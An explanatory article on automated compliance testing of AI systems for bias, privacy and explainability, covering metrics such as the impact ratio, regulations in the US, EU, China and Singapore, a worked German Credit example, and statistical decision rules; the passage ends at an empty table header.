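# Automated testing of AI systems for explainability, privacy and bias compliance

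## What is an automated compliance test made of?

An automated compliance test is a program that measures a property of an AI system, such as bias, privacy or explainability, and compares the result with a rule to give a verdict. The system might be a model that scores loan applicants, software that sorts job applications, or a chatbot. The rule might come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy. Developers run these tests while they build a system, sometimes after every change, and auditors or regulators may run them later or read the stored results.

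People use the results to flag possible problems or to verify compliance, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A flag means that something may be wrong and needs a closer look. Verification requires evidence strong enough to conclude that a system meets a stated requirement within a stated scope. A test can be useful for flagging problems even if finding none does not verify that the system complies.

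### Bias, privacy and explainability

Bias here means that a system treats groups of people unequally in a way that a law or policy restricts. The groups are defined by legally protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity. A model learns its behaviour from data, so it can pick up an inequality from past records without anyone intending it. Removing sex or ethnicity from the inputs does not guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, may correlate with them. Many bias tests therefore measure outcomes, such as how many people in each group get a loan or an interview.

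Privacy concerns what a system reveals about the people whose data went into it. A language model may reproduce a phone number from its training text. Models also often behave a little differently on records they were trained on, so someone who can query a model may be able to work out whether a given record was in the training data. Researchers call this attack membership inference. If a model was trained only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

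Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a particular output. Some laws require it directly. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), US lenders must give rejected applicants specific and accurate principal reasons for the decision, whether or not a machine-learning model made it. Such a model may combine many inputs into one score without giving any reasons. Lenders can then run a second program that produces a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input's contribution to the output. It is easy to test whether an explanation exists, but much harder to test its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what the model used to reach its output.

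### The parts of a test

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its scoring model disadvantages women. The property being tested is equal treatment by sex, and the metric is a number used as a proxy for it. The program computes the metric on a set of records, the test data, and compares it with a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. The result of that comparison is the verdict. The stored evidence records what ran, on which data and with what result, so that someone else can check it later.

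The step from property to metric is where most of the meaning can get lost. Two quantities recur in bias testing:

selection rate = members of a group who receive the favourable outcome ÷ all members of the group

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most favoured group

If a bank gives loans to 90 of 200 women and 180 of 300 men, the selection rates are 0.45 and 0.60, and the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The bank fails if the threshold is 0.80, which many test authors take from the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline. A test author could equally have subtracted one rate from the other. The difference is 0.15, so the bank would pass if the limit were 0.20.

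After choosing the impact ratio, the test writer still has to decide which outcome counts as favourable, which group counts as privileged, and whether to test the model or the dataset. In AIF360, an open-source library of fairness metrics, the first two are settings of the function that computes the ratio. The result describes the model if the user supplies its predictions, and the dataset if the user supplies only the true outcomes.

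The terminology is also confusing. AIF360 calls the ratio "disparate impact", while *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to another library, Fairlearn, lists that phrase as another name for demographic parity, the condition that selection rates are equal across groups. Disparate impact is also a doctrine of US labour law, and the online guide *Group Fairness Metrics* describes demographic parity as only "very loosely inspired" by it. Choosing demographic parity means taking a position on what fairness requires because, as *Group Fairness Metrics* points out, a classifier that makes no errors cannot satisfy it if the groups really do differ in how often the good outcome occurs.

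### What different checks can conclude

Compliance software mixes four kinds of check, and a report may print the same green tick for all of them.

An existence check tests whether a document or feature is present. Compliance software from Venturalitica, a Spanish company, includes one that records whether the developer called the testing function during a session. The company's *API Reference* links this check to the EU AI Act's article on risk management. A pass shows that somebody ran a test, but the test may have failed. If a rule requires a document, however, its absence is enough to show noncompliance.

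A detector check searches for instances of a fault. A program might send a chatbot thousands of prompts and scan the replies for phone numbers, or it might run paired tests, which change one personal attribute in an input, keep the rest fixed and compare the outputs. Detectors raise false alarms, so a hit needs confirming before anyone treats it as a violation. One confirmed hit proves that the system can produce the fault, but finding none doesn't prove that it can't, because other inputs might trigger the fault or the detector might have failed to recognise it.

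A threshold check compares a measured value with a limit. The result directly covers only the tested records. Extending it to next year's applicants requires test data that resemble them and a sample large enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, which statisticians express through confidence bounds. Sometimes only the tested records matter. Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide* gives k-anonymity of at least 5 as an example of a privacy control, meaning that every row in a table shares its identifying details with at least four others. A program can check this exactly for the whole table, but a pass does not show that nobody can learn anything about a person in it.

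A proof check tests whether a mathematical argument holds. The main example in this field is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a system's output. A number called epsilon sets the limit. A valid proof covers every input, which no amount of sampling can do, but it depends on its assumptions, including that the running code does what the proof describes.

### A control that a machine can read

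In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) show in unusual detail how the parts of a test fit together. They argue that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks specify what organisations must assure but provide no format that software can execute. To fill this gap, they add 16 AI properties to OSCAL, a language from the US standards agency NIST for writing cybersecurity requirements as structured files. The paper discloses that Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalitica, which develops the software in the paper.

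Each requirement in such a file is a control. Their example for gender bias in lending has a metric (disparate impact, measured as the impact ratio), an operator ("greater than or equal to") and a threshold (0.8). Other fields give the source of the threshold, here the four-fifths rule, and link the control to an entry in the company's risk register. The software looks up the metric's function, runs it on the data, compares the result with the threshold and records "satisfied" or "not satisfied". If the control fails, the software also creates a risk entry and adds an item to a to-do list for repairs.

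The enforcement mode, set by one word in a text file, determines what happens next. In monitor mode, the software logs the result without sending an alert, so a failed control may go unnoticed. In warn mode, it sends an alert and lets the work continue. In block mode, it raises an error that halts the model's training.

Alongside the test, seven probes collect evidence that includes the software packages in use, the hardware, the structure of the training script and digital fingerprints of the data files, which change if anyone alters the data. This helps an auditor check whether the reported run took place on the reported data. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also validated their result files against NIST's official schema, but this checks only the format, so a file with a wrong number in the right field would still pass.

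The program leaves other gaps that a reader of the results might not notice. It skips any control that lacks a necessary input, such as the model's predictions, without showing a message, according to the *Policy Authoring Guide*. A strict mode treats these skipped controls as errors, but it is off by default except in automated build systems. Users can also enter metric values computed elsewhere, and the program then does only the comparison.

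### One dataset, four answers

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested their controls on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans that fairness researchers often use. They ran three controls on the data before training and two on the finished model.

| Stage | Control | Measured | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender impact ratio | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
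| Before training | Age impact ratio | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender difference in selection rates | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

The gender ratio of 0.818 narrowly passes. However, in the text beside the table, the paper reports a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787. That ratio would fail and, in block mode, stop the training.

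*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports 310 women and 690 men in the same file, of whom 109 women and 191 men defaulted. Those counts give exactly the two percentages, 35.16% and 27.68%, so the "positive" outcome in the text is a bad loan. Counting good loans instead gives 64.8% for women and 72.3% for men, and a ratio of 0.897, which passes comfortably. Swapping the favourable outcome for the unfavourable one changes the impact ratio, even though the people and the percentage-point gap between the groups stay the same.

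Neither calculation yields the 0.818 in the table. The likely explanation is in Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial that runs the same controls and gets the same value. It uses a column called Attribute9 as gender. The file's original documentation, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), shows that this column combines sex with marital status. The share of good loans for each code can be calculated from a German codebook for the same data, the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*. The lowest share is 30 of 50 and the highest is 402 of 548, and dividing the lowest by the highest gives 0.818. In the codebook, these two codes stand for divorced or separated men and married or widowed men, so the gender control seems to have passed on a comparison between two groups of men.

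The repository's corrected release, *South German Credit* (2019), warns that sex cannot be recovered from the column, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. The "310 women" therefore include many men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data behind fairness research, found that many studies went on extracting sex from the column after the correction. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a paper on trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, still builds its gender variable this way. The Hamburg codebook prints separate percentages for the men and women who share the code, which work out to 204 men and 106 women. If that split is right, 70.2% of the women and 70.0% of the men in the file repaid, and the ratio is 0.996.

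| What the test compares | Rates | Ratio | Verdict at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, by sex as first documented | 27.7% and 35.2% | 0.787 | Fail |
| Good loans, lowest and highest code in the combined column | 60.0% and 73.4% | 0.818 | Pass |
| Good loans, by sex as first documented | 64.8% and 72.3% | 0.897 | Pass |
| Good loans, by sex in the Hamburg codebook | 70.0% and 70.2% | 0.996 | Pass |

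All four rows use the same loans and the same threshold. None of them measures whether loan approvals favour one gender, which is what the tutorial's control is supposed to cover. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains, everyone in the file got a loan. The outcome column records who repaid, and whoever assembled the data deliberately oversampled bad loans. If a bank had refused half the women who applied, this test could not have detected it.

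The remaining controls involve similar choices. The tutorial describes the imbalance control as requiring rejected loans to make up at least 20% of the data. Bad loans make up 30%, but the software reports 0.429 because it divides the 300 bad loans by the 700 good ones. By that measure, a dataset with 17% bad loans would pass.

The age control uses age in years. If the software treats every year as its own group, a few borrowers can decide the result. For example, if two of seven loans were repaid at one age and all loans were repaid at another, the ratio would be 0.286. The failure may reflect real discrimination against some age group or just the tiny size of the groups. It is a reasonable flag, but it needs much more work before it can count as a finding about age bias.

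For the finished model, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues reweighted the training records so that gender and repayment looked statistically independent. They report that the gender difference then fell to 0.012, with accuracy at 0.795. The file has no usable record of sex, so the 0.012 figure has the fault described above. The accuracy threshold is also very easy to meet. A model that labelled all 1,000 borrowers as good would be right 70% of the time and treat every group identically, so it would pass both controls. The sample accuracy control in the *Policy Authoring Guide* uses a threshold of 0.80, which the paper's model would not meet.

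Their other trial used a model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans, with checks split by patients' age and gender. It produced 37 evaluation rows, but the paper reports none of the scores. The trial still shows that the format can accommodate a very different kind of test. Language models and recommender systems remain future work.

Errors of this kind can carry over into automatically written compliance documents. In the last step of Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the same loan example, a language model drafts the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires and cites the measured values as proof of compliance.

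### Measurement without a pass mark

Singapore's AI Verify toolkit leaves out the threshold. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the current version tests models that work on tables or images. The fairness tests compare error rates between groups, such as the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejects. For explainability, the toolkit charts how predictions change as one input changes, and how much each input contributes, calculated with an attribution method called Shapley values. The robustness tests alter the data, for instance by blurring images, and measure how much accuracy drops. None of the technical tests covers privacy. Companies also complete 11 checklists with 85 criteria, which record their governance processes.

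AI Verify Foundation's 2023 primer, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, stated that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards" and therefore has no pass or fail. It also could not test generative AI. The foundation's current product page, *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, still limits the toolkit to traditional models. It lists tests and customisable reports but does not mention a pass mark. A company that runs the toolkit gets numbers and charts, and somebody else has to decide whether, for example, a gap of six percentage points in error rates is acceptable. This is more candid than declaring a pass against an arbitrary limit, but it also means that a customer cannot tell from the phrase "tested with AI Verify" how well the system did.

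Others can add the missing rule. The Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) chose to run AI Verify's tests inside its own software and recorded its reasoning in *AMT-0005 Add support to run technical tests via AI Verify*. The tests return structured data that the ministry can store and process as it likes. One drawback it lists is that a test's outcome depends on how the test's developer chose to implement it.

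## Which laws and standards give a test something to check against?

A test needs a rule to produce a verdict, and laws differ widely in how much of that rule they supply. A few specify a number. New York City prescribes a calculation for hiring software but sets no pass mark. Most other requirements, including nearly all of the EU's, use words such as "appropriate" or "meaningful", so the test writer has to decide what to measure and what value would comply.

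### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold in bias testing is four-fifths, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four US federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination. The agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above four-fifths.

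Software tends to treat 0.80 as a fixed cutoff, ignoring the word "generally". Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. Suppose one firm hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1. Another firm hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women. Its ratio is 0.84, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that size among so many people. A program that only compares the ratio with 0.80 flags the first firm and passes the second, although the second firm's numbers are much stronger evidence of unequal selection.

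An impact ratio below 0.80 doesn't establish unlawful discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the steps of a disparate-impact claim, in which a worker challenges a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The impact ratio bears only on the first step, and it measures the disparity but doesn't identify its cause.

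The Guidelines also cover only employment, and only race, sex and ethnicity, not age. When compliance software applies the 0.80 threshold to loans, as in Venturalitica's German Credit example, it uses a number from a rule that does not cover them.

### What remains of the rule in US federal policy

Since 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds. For employment, which falls under Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Guidelines are unconstitutional.

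Its main argument is that liability for statistical gaps gives employers an incentive to protect themselves by making decisions based on race, which is itself illegal. The opinion cites New Haven, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better on it, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. According to the Office, a disparity should create liability only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination, and courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. On that reading, a low impact ratio would rarely be enough to make an employer liable.

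The opinion does not bind the courts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Congress wrote this form of liability into Title VII in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it.

The EEOC may soon drop the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December. That report needs confirming, because TrustList is a small trade site and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), which covers another 2–1 vote by the commission on the same day, does not mention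 the Guidelines.

Rescission would have a limited effect. The EEOC (2026) states in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule was therefore always guidance, and in 1988 a Supreme Court plurality called it no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. The EEOC also says in its summary that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. An employer can still use 0.80 to flag gaps that need a closer look. Treating a pass as protection from a lawsuit would be unwise, as it was before 2025.

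### China's limits for generative AI

GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical limits for generative AI services offered to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction ties it to the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

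At least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs must be free of all 31 listed risks, which include discriminatory content, privacy violations, and many political and commercial risks. Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it must check again and apply the same limit.

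The percentages in these rules depend on how the provider measures them, so the rules are harder to automate than they look. Under the standard, providers can check training data with manual spot checks, keyword searches and classification models. If 8% of a source is illegal and a classifier misses half of that, the measured share is 4% and the source passes. For outputs, the test method is in an appendix of reference methods.

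The 90% rate also combines very different failures into one score. If a sample of 1,000 outputs contains 50 replies to questions about private individuals, and the model reveals personal data in all 50, it still scores 95% and meets the limit as long as the other 950 outputs are acceptable. Measuring privacy or discrimination in particular would require a separate score for each.

Much of the standard contains no numbers. Providers must obtain consent before training on personal information, but a program can check this only where consent records exist. They must also take technical measures to improve accuracy, but the standard sets no required level. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

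### New York City's calculation without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 specifies what to calculate but sets no passing result. An employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

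The city's rules require the auditor of a tool that selects people to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. The scoring rate replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report its numbers and rate.

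Local Law 144 does not set a minimum passing ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has met the audit requirement. An employer that skips the audit has broken the law even if its tool is perfectly balanced. A program can therefore verify compliance with much of the law by checking dates, published figures and the calculation, without assessing whether the tool is fair. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratios could be evidence under them.

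The median rule can also hide disparities at the top of the ranking. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. The prescribed figure is correct, but it is based on a cut-off that this employer never uses.

The law takes its groups from the sex, race and ethnicity categories that large employers use in their annual reports to the EEOC. NPR reported a vote to end this reporting requirement. The city may now need to write the categories into its own law or rules so that auditors know which groups to test.

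### The EU AI Act's open words

Most of the EU AI Act's testable requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and public benefits. Article 9 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name, to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose, but it does not set the threshold values. The articles most relevant to bias, privacy and explainability also impose requirements mostly without setting specific values.

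| Article | Main requirement | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Examine data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination; use "sufficiently representative" data | Each group's share of the data, missing values, outcomes by group | Which population the data should match, and how closely |
| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output | Whether the instructions exist and contain the required items | Whether those users can in fact interpret the output |
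| 15 | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; declare the accuracy | Whether a new measurement matches the declared figure | Whether the declared figure is good enough |
| 86 | Give affected people "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Whether an explanation exists, and whether the factors it names affect the output | Whether it is clear to the person who receives it |

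Article 15 also partly covers privacy by requiring protection, where appropriate, against attacks on confidentiality. An obvious test would be to try to recover training records from a model, but the article sets no maximum success rate for such an attack.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers Articles 10, 13 and 15, so a vendor that reports a system as "compliant with Article 10" in 2026 is measuring it against a duty that is not yet binding. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is less clear when people can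 start to rely on it.

### Reasons, logic and anonymity

Some broadly worded duties already apply. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

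That last suggestion is easy to test automatically. If a lender tells an applicant that an extra €300 of monthly income would have led to approval, a program can change that input, rerun the model and check whether the decision changes. The program cannot check whether the applicant understood the explanation. If the model contains trade secrets, the company must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

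For privacy, a basic legal question is whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, either directly or by querying the model. The assessment has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

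The Board lists attacks that developers can test for, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, but it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". For example, if an attack correctly identifies training records 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, a developer can't tell from the Opinion whether the model passes. If the documentation, including test records, doesn't let a regulator confirm that the developer took effective steps to make the model anonymous, the regulator may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data.

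US lenders have a more concrete duty to give rejected loan applicants specific reasons, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. They can state the reasons in the rejection notice or supply them on request. They cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. A program can search notices for such phrases and check that each stated reason is a factor the model scored. It can also count the reasons, since giving more than four is unlikely to help, according to the rule's official commentary.

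Checking that the lender picked the right reasons is harder, because the commentary accepts more than one method. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for repayment history. People who just qualified average 18 and 30, so repayment history is the bigger shortfall, at 10 points against 8. All applicants average 25 and 32, which makes income the bigger shortfall, at 15 points against 12. The lender could properly put either reason first, so a test that accepts only one would wrongly flag a lender that chose the other.

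### How European standards fill the gaps

The EU usually uses harmonised standards to make open-ended legal wording more precise. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard in support of a law, and may then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, anyone who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. In its request for AI standards, the Commission explains that this presumption covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 only as far as the cited standard covers them. Companies may choose another route, but they must then show that it satisfies the law.

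The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act. That article requires providers to have a system of procedures, responsibilities and records for keeping their products compliant. The October 2025 draft, available through CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on verification and validation, data management, monitoring after release and handling nonconformities.

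A program can check whether a provider keeps such records. That may be valuable, because a test is of little use if nobody knows which version of a system it covered or what happened after a failure. But good testing procedures do not determine how large a difference between men and women is acceptable, and citing EN 18286 did not create a presumption that any particular system is unbiased.

Another standard, the draft prEN 18283, is meant to deal with bias directly. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project's entry from the German standards body DIN, it covers bias in data and bias that results from the algorithm's design. The draft has been open for comment since October 2026 and can still change, and following it does not yet bring a presumption of conformity.

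*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the draft's procedure. Providers identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, they select a metric, explain why it is suitable and commit to an error tolerance before testing. They record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft also requires the provider to prove that the system is acceptable. Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A tool that ranks applicants could therefore pass even if recruiters who use the ranking hire unequally.

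The choice of metric can determine whether a system passes. Napolitano imagines a recruitment tool that considers 100 candidates with blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 with red shoes, 20 of them qualified. If the tool recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, it picks 40 with blue shoes and 16 with red. This treats qualified candidates equally, but the impact ratio is 0.40, far below four-fifths. If it recommends 30 from each group, the ratio is 1, but at least ten of the recommended red-shoe candidates are unqualified. A provider could reasonably defend either metric, and the draft acknowledges that no system can optimise all metrics at once.

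### Letting each organisation set the threshold

Singapore has gone furthest in explaining how an organisation might choose its own test thresholds. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, has issued voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The guidelines reject a universal baseline because the harm from an error depends on how the application is used. A made-up fact in a poetry app matters little, but one in a medical chatbot could lead to injury.

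The Starter Kit recommends public benchmarks for some risks, such as harmful content, but none for bias in decisions or for data leakage. The characteristics that should influence a decision differ between uses such as hiring and lending, so what counts as fair differs too. Leakage depends on which sensitive data an application can reach, and a public benchmark would not cover the contents of a company's customer records.

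Each organisation sets its own threshold before testing, so that it has to think about acceptable risk and cannot change the threshold after seeing the scores. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", such as a threshold of zero failures for illegal content in a benchmark test. IMDA adds that a system that passes may still produce such content in rare cases. If a regulation sets a numerical threshold, that is also a hard gate.

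For other risks, the organisation can compare the application with human performance on the same task, similar products, the underlying language model or an earlier version. If none of these is available, it can run a small sample test and base the threshold on the results.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses a mixture of these approaches in Litmus, its testing service for public-sector chatbots. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so a chatbot tested on the full set could give 80 unsafe responses and still meet the threshold. GovTech allows some failures on the reasoning that most users are harmless and no application can withstand every inventive attack. Agencies can adjust the threshold, but any failure on a high-stakes question requires investigation, whatever the overall score. The 95% threshold cannot be compared with China's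 90% because the two tests use different prompts and cover different faults.

Some of this advice is easy to misuse. If a firm's recruiters have favoured men for years, software that favours men to the same degree will meet a threshold based on human performance. A threshold based on a sample test may only describe how the system already behaves. IMDA also allows organisations to lower a threshold after testing if they can justify it, for instance because a later safeguard would catch the errors. That can be sensible, but it reopens the question of what result is acceptable, which setting the threshold in advance was supposed to settle. An auditor would need to see the original threshold, the revised one and the reason for the change.

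### Fixed numbers or context?

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that the company under test does not choose it. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and compare one company with another. Regulators can also use the threshold to decide which cases to examine first, as US agencies did with the four-fifths rule, without settling what fairness means for every job. A crude threshold can do this reasonably well if people treat the result as a reason to investigate further.

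Problems arise when people read too much into the number. The four-fifths rule has spread to lending software, which it was never meant for, and a company can meet it while rejecting well-qualified members of a group and accepting poorly qualified ones. The rule may also encourage employers to manage the ratio instead of fixing the selection method, which is the Office of Legal Counsel's main practical objection. One can accept that concern without accepting the office's legal conclusion. A validated selection method with a ratio of 0.75 may be more defensible than an arbitrary one with a ratio of 0.85.

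Context-specific thresholds avoid these problems but give the provider a great deal of power. Napolitano points out that the bias profile in the European draft would go to the authorities but not to the people the system affects. Most high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit also need no outside audit before release, so the provider would choose the metric, set the tolerance, run the test and declare the result.

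Napolitano gives the example of Facebook's job advertisements in France. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed an advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and one for mechanics to women only 6% of the time. Meta replied that its algorithm tries to reach the people most likely to be interested. A company that agreed could choose a metric that rewards predicted interest, and its system might then pass a bias test. France's equality regulator found the practice discriminatory in October 2025, but only after outsiders had measured who saw the advertisements.

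Fixed limits make most sense where almost everyone agrees that a failure is unacceptable, as with IMDA's hard gates. For bias, where reasonable metrics conflict, the case for letting the threshold vary with the use is stronger. But the provider should have to publish the metric, the tolerance and its reasons for choosing them before it runs the test. The European draft would require the provider to make those choices in advance but would let it keep them private.

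## When does a result show that a system meets a standard?

Even a clear threshold leaves open how sure a tester must be that the system meets it. A test measures a sample, such as last month's applicants, while the standard usually covers everyone the system will judge. A different sample of 200 applicants could give a different impact ratio, even with the same model. The test author therefore needs a rule for deciding whether the system passes when the data are inconclusive.

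### Two decision rules

A pass-by-default rule passes a system unless the data show a violation, while a pass-on-evidence rule passes it only if the data show compliance. The two rules usually give the same result when there is plenty of data and the system is far from the threshold, but they often give different results when there is little data.

The two kinds of test differ in their null hypothesis, the claim that testers assume until the data contradict it. In a pass-by-default test, the null hypothesis is that the system complies, for example that it selects men and women at equal rates. In a pass-on-evidence test, the null hypothesis is that the system violates the standard, for example that its true impact ratio is below 0.80. The p-value is the chance of seeing data at least this far from the null hypothesis if it were true. Testers usually reject the null hypothesis when p is below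 0.05, but a higher p-value does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

Under a pass-by-default rule, a provider that collects little data will probably pass, because a small sample rarely proves anything. The people affected by the system then bear the consequences of thin data. A pass-on-evidence rule shifts those consequences to the provider, because a fair system can fail for lack of data. That is hard on small companies, but it gives providers a reason to collect more.

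The right rule depends on which mistake is worse. A regulator deciding which of 500 employers to investigate can reasonably pass most of them by default, but anyone who wants to say that a system meets a standard should pass it only if there is evidence that it does. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that wrongly finding a system compliant is the worse error, because nobody then repairs it and people may come to harm. It adds that false alarms can do damage too, since an unnecessary repair might make a compliant system noncompliant. The draft European bias standard, prEN 18283, puts the burden of proof on the provider.

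Simple threshold checks, such as those in Venturalitica's software, follow neither rule because they ignore sampling error. A system whose true value lies exactly on the limit passes about half the time by chance.

### "No significant difference"

Suppose a hiring tool considers 40 men and 40 women and selects 20 of the men (50%) and 12 of the women (30%). The impact ratio is 0.60, far below four-fifths. The standard test for a difference between two rates, with n people in each group, is:

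z = (difference between the rates) ÷ √(2 × m × (1 − m) ÷ n)

Here m is the average of the two rates, 0.40, so z = 0.20 ÷ 0.11 = 1.83. If the tool treated both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The p-value of 0.07 is above 0.05, so the tool passes by default.

Testers might report this as "no significant difference", which is easy to misread as "no difference". The data are compatible with a true impact ratio from about 0.34 to 1.06. The sample was also too small. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, a test of this size would miss the gap more than half the time. Passing is even easier if the null hypothesis is that the ratio is at least 0.80, instead of exactly 1. The p-value is then about 0.16.

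A pass-on-evidence rule uses a confidence bound instead. For an impact ratio, a common approximation of the one-sided 95% lower bound is:

s = √((1 − a) ÷ (n × a) + (1 − b) ÷ (n × b))

lower bound = (b ÷ a) × e^(−1.645 × s)

The selection rate is a for the most favoured group and b for the other. In the example, the bound is 0.37, so the data do not come close to verifying a ratio of 0.80.

Suppose another tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90. With 200 people in each group, the lower bound is 0.76, which is still too low. With 1,000 in each group, it is 0.83, and the tool passes.

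| People per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | p-value for equal rates | Lower bound | Pass by default? | Ratio of 0.80 verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
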